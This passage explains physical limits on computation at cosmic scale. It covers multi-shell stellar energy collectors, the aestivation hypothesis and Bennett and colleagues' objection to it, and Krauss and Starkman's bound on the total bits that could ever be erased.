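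The result is different for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, as all present chips do. If an operation needs the same energy at any temperature, each shell can use the star's energy again. Wright calculated that five shells could together use 3.56 times the star's output. The table adds the mass each shell would need around the Sun, assuming one kilogram per square metre.

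| Temperature of shell | Usable power, as a share of the star's output | Mass of shell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.83 | 26 Vestas |
| 300 K | 0.70 | 3,200 Vestas |
| 100 K | 0.67 | 11 Earths |
| 30 K | 0.70 | Three times the mass of all the planets |
| 10 K | 0.67 | A third of the Sun's mass |

Each additional shell adds about as much power as the one before but needs around 100 times as much material. Two or three shells might be worthwhile for an inefficient computer, but making the chips more efficient could bring a far larger gain without adding mass.

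Wright's finding that a small swarm works best close to its star also affects where astronomers should look. At a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the Vesta swarm would absorb about 9 per cent of the Sun's light. That is almost enough for Project Hephaistos to detect, but the swarm would be hotter than those modelled in that search.

### The argument for waiting

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that old civilizations may be saving their energy until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

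The argument starts from the Landauer limit. With energy E, a computer at temperature T can erase at most

N = E / (kT ln 2)

bits, so halving the temperature doubles the number. The coldest surroundings generally available are the background radiation left over from the early universe, which is now at about 2.7 kelvin. As space expands, this radiation cools. Because the expansion is accelerating, its temperature will eventually halve every 10 to 14 billion years. The cooling will stop at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because an accelerating universe has a horizon that gives off a faint radiation of its own. The ratio of the two temperatures is 10³⁰, so the same energy could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Reaching that temperature takes about 100 halvings, or 1.4 trillion years by Sandberg and colleagues' estimate.

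With a gain that large, the Earth's mass, turned entirely into energy, could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today. A civilization that waits need not cover its stars with collectors. A typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its life, so the civilization loses little by letting it shine, provided it can later turn matter into energy. A mind that paused itself would not experience the wait, though it would need machines to guard its property against rivals.

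The full gain is probably out of reach. At about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, even a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, errors would come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling does not reduce. If the civilization began computing at that temperature, after about 270 billion years, the gain would be a factor of about 270 million.

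### Why a patient mind might start now

Charles Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, and two colleagues disputed the argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019). They pointed out that the argument assumes a computer must send its waste entropy into the background radiation, when the computer could put that entropy into ordinary matter instead.

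Suppose a civilization has two tanks of gas, one hot and one cold. It can run an ideal engine between them to power the erasure of bits, putting the resulting disorder into the cold tank, until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase equals the increase in the tanks' total entropy, measured in bits. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of outer space, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

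Waiting begins to pay only when a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought everything to one temperature. If that matter has a constant heat capacity C and is at temperature T₀, while the background is at T, the civilization can erase

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T₀/T − 1 − ln(T₀/T))

bits. With matter at 10 kelvin, a civilization that waited for the background to cool from 5 kelvin to 1 kelvin could erase about 22 times as many bits as one that used the difference at once. Even then, it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and using that as the cold tank.

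This is a strong objection to the aestivation hypothesis as an explanation for why we see no aliens. The present universe is far from a single temperature, since it is full of hot stars and cold dust. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should take control of matter early, even matter that seems useless. If they are right, the many untouched stars are better evidence that no such civilization is nearby.

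A civilization still has reason to conserve its resources, because any disorder it releases into space today uses up capacity it could have saved. A mind with limited supplies and plenty of time should also think slowly, to waste less energy on each step. Neither point is a reason to leave swarm Vesta switched off, because the sunlight it did not collect would escape into space. The sheets could not simply store the energy either, because in about three hours each kilogram of sheet would collect enough to split a kilogram of silica into silicon and oxygen.

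### A limit on all future computing

In 1979, Dyson suggested that a civilization with a fixed supply of energy might think forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. Ćirković and Radujkov point out in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that this fails if the universe's temperature has a minimum, because erasing a bit then always uses at least a fixed amount of energy.

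Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much energy anyone could ever gather. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation, and beam it home. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, light from galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, will never arrive. Only machines within half that distance could send anything back, which limits them to an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The total that reaches home is a sixty-fourth of the energy in the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

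Dividing this by the Landauer limit at the final temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. If the machines instead computed where they are and sent back only their answers, the total would be about a sixth as large, because each machine eventually loses contact with home.

Reversible computing would allow more steps than this, but not an unlimited number, because correcting errors would eventually use up the energy. The bound also depends on the acceleration continuing at a constant rate. If it increased, the limit would be much lower, and if it stopped, the calculation would no longer apply.

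Swarm Vesta, erasing 10⁴⁴ bits a second, would take about 4 × 10⁶⁸ years to reach the limit. Computing capacity that grew exponentially would reach it much sooner. Krauss and Starkman calculated that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years. If the capacity of the world's AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, and each operation counted as one bit, the chips would reach the limit in about 217 years.
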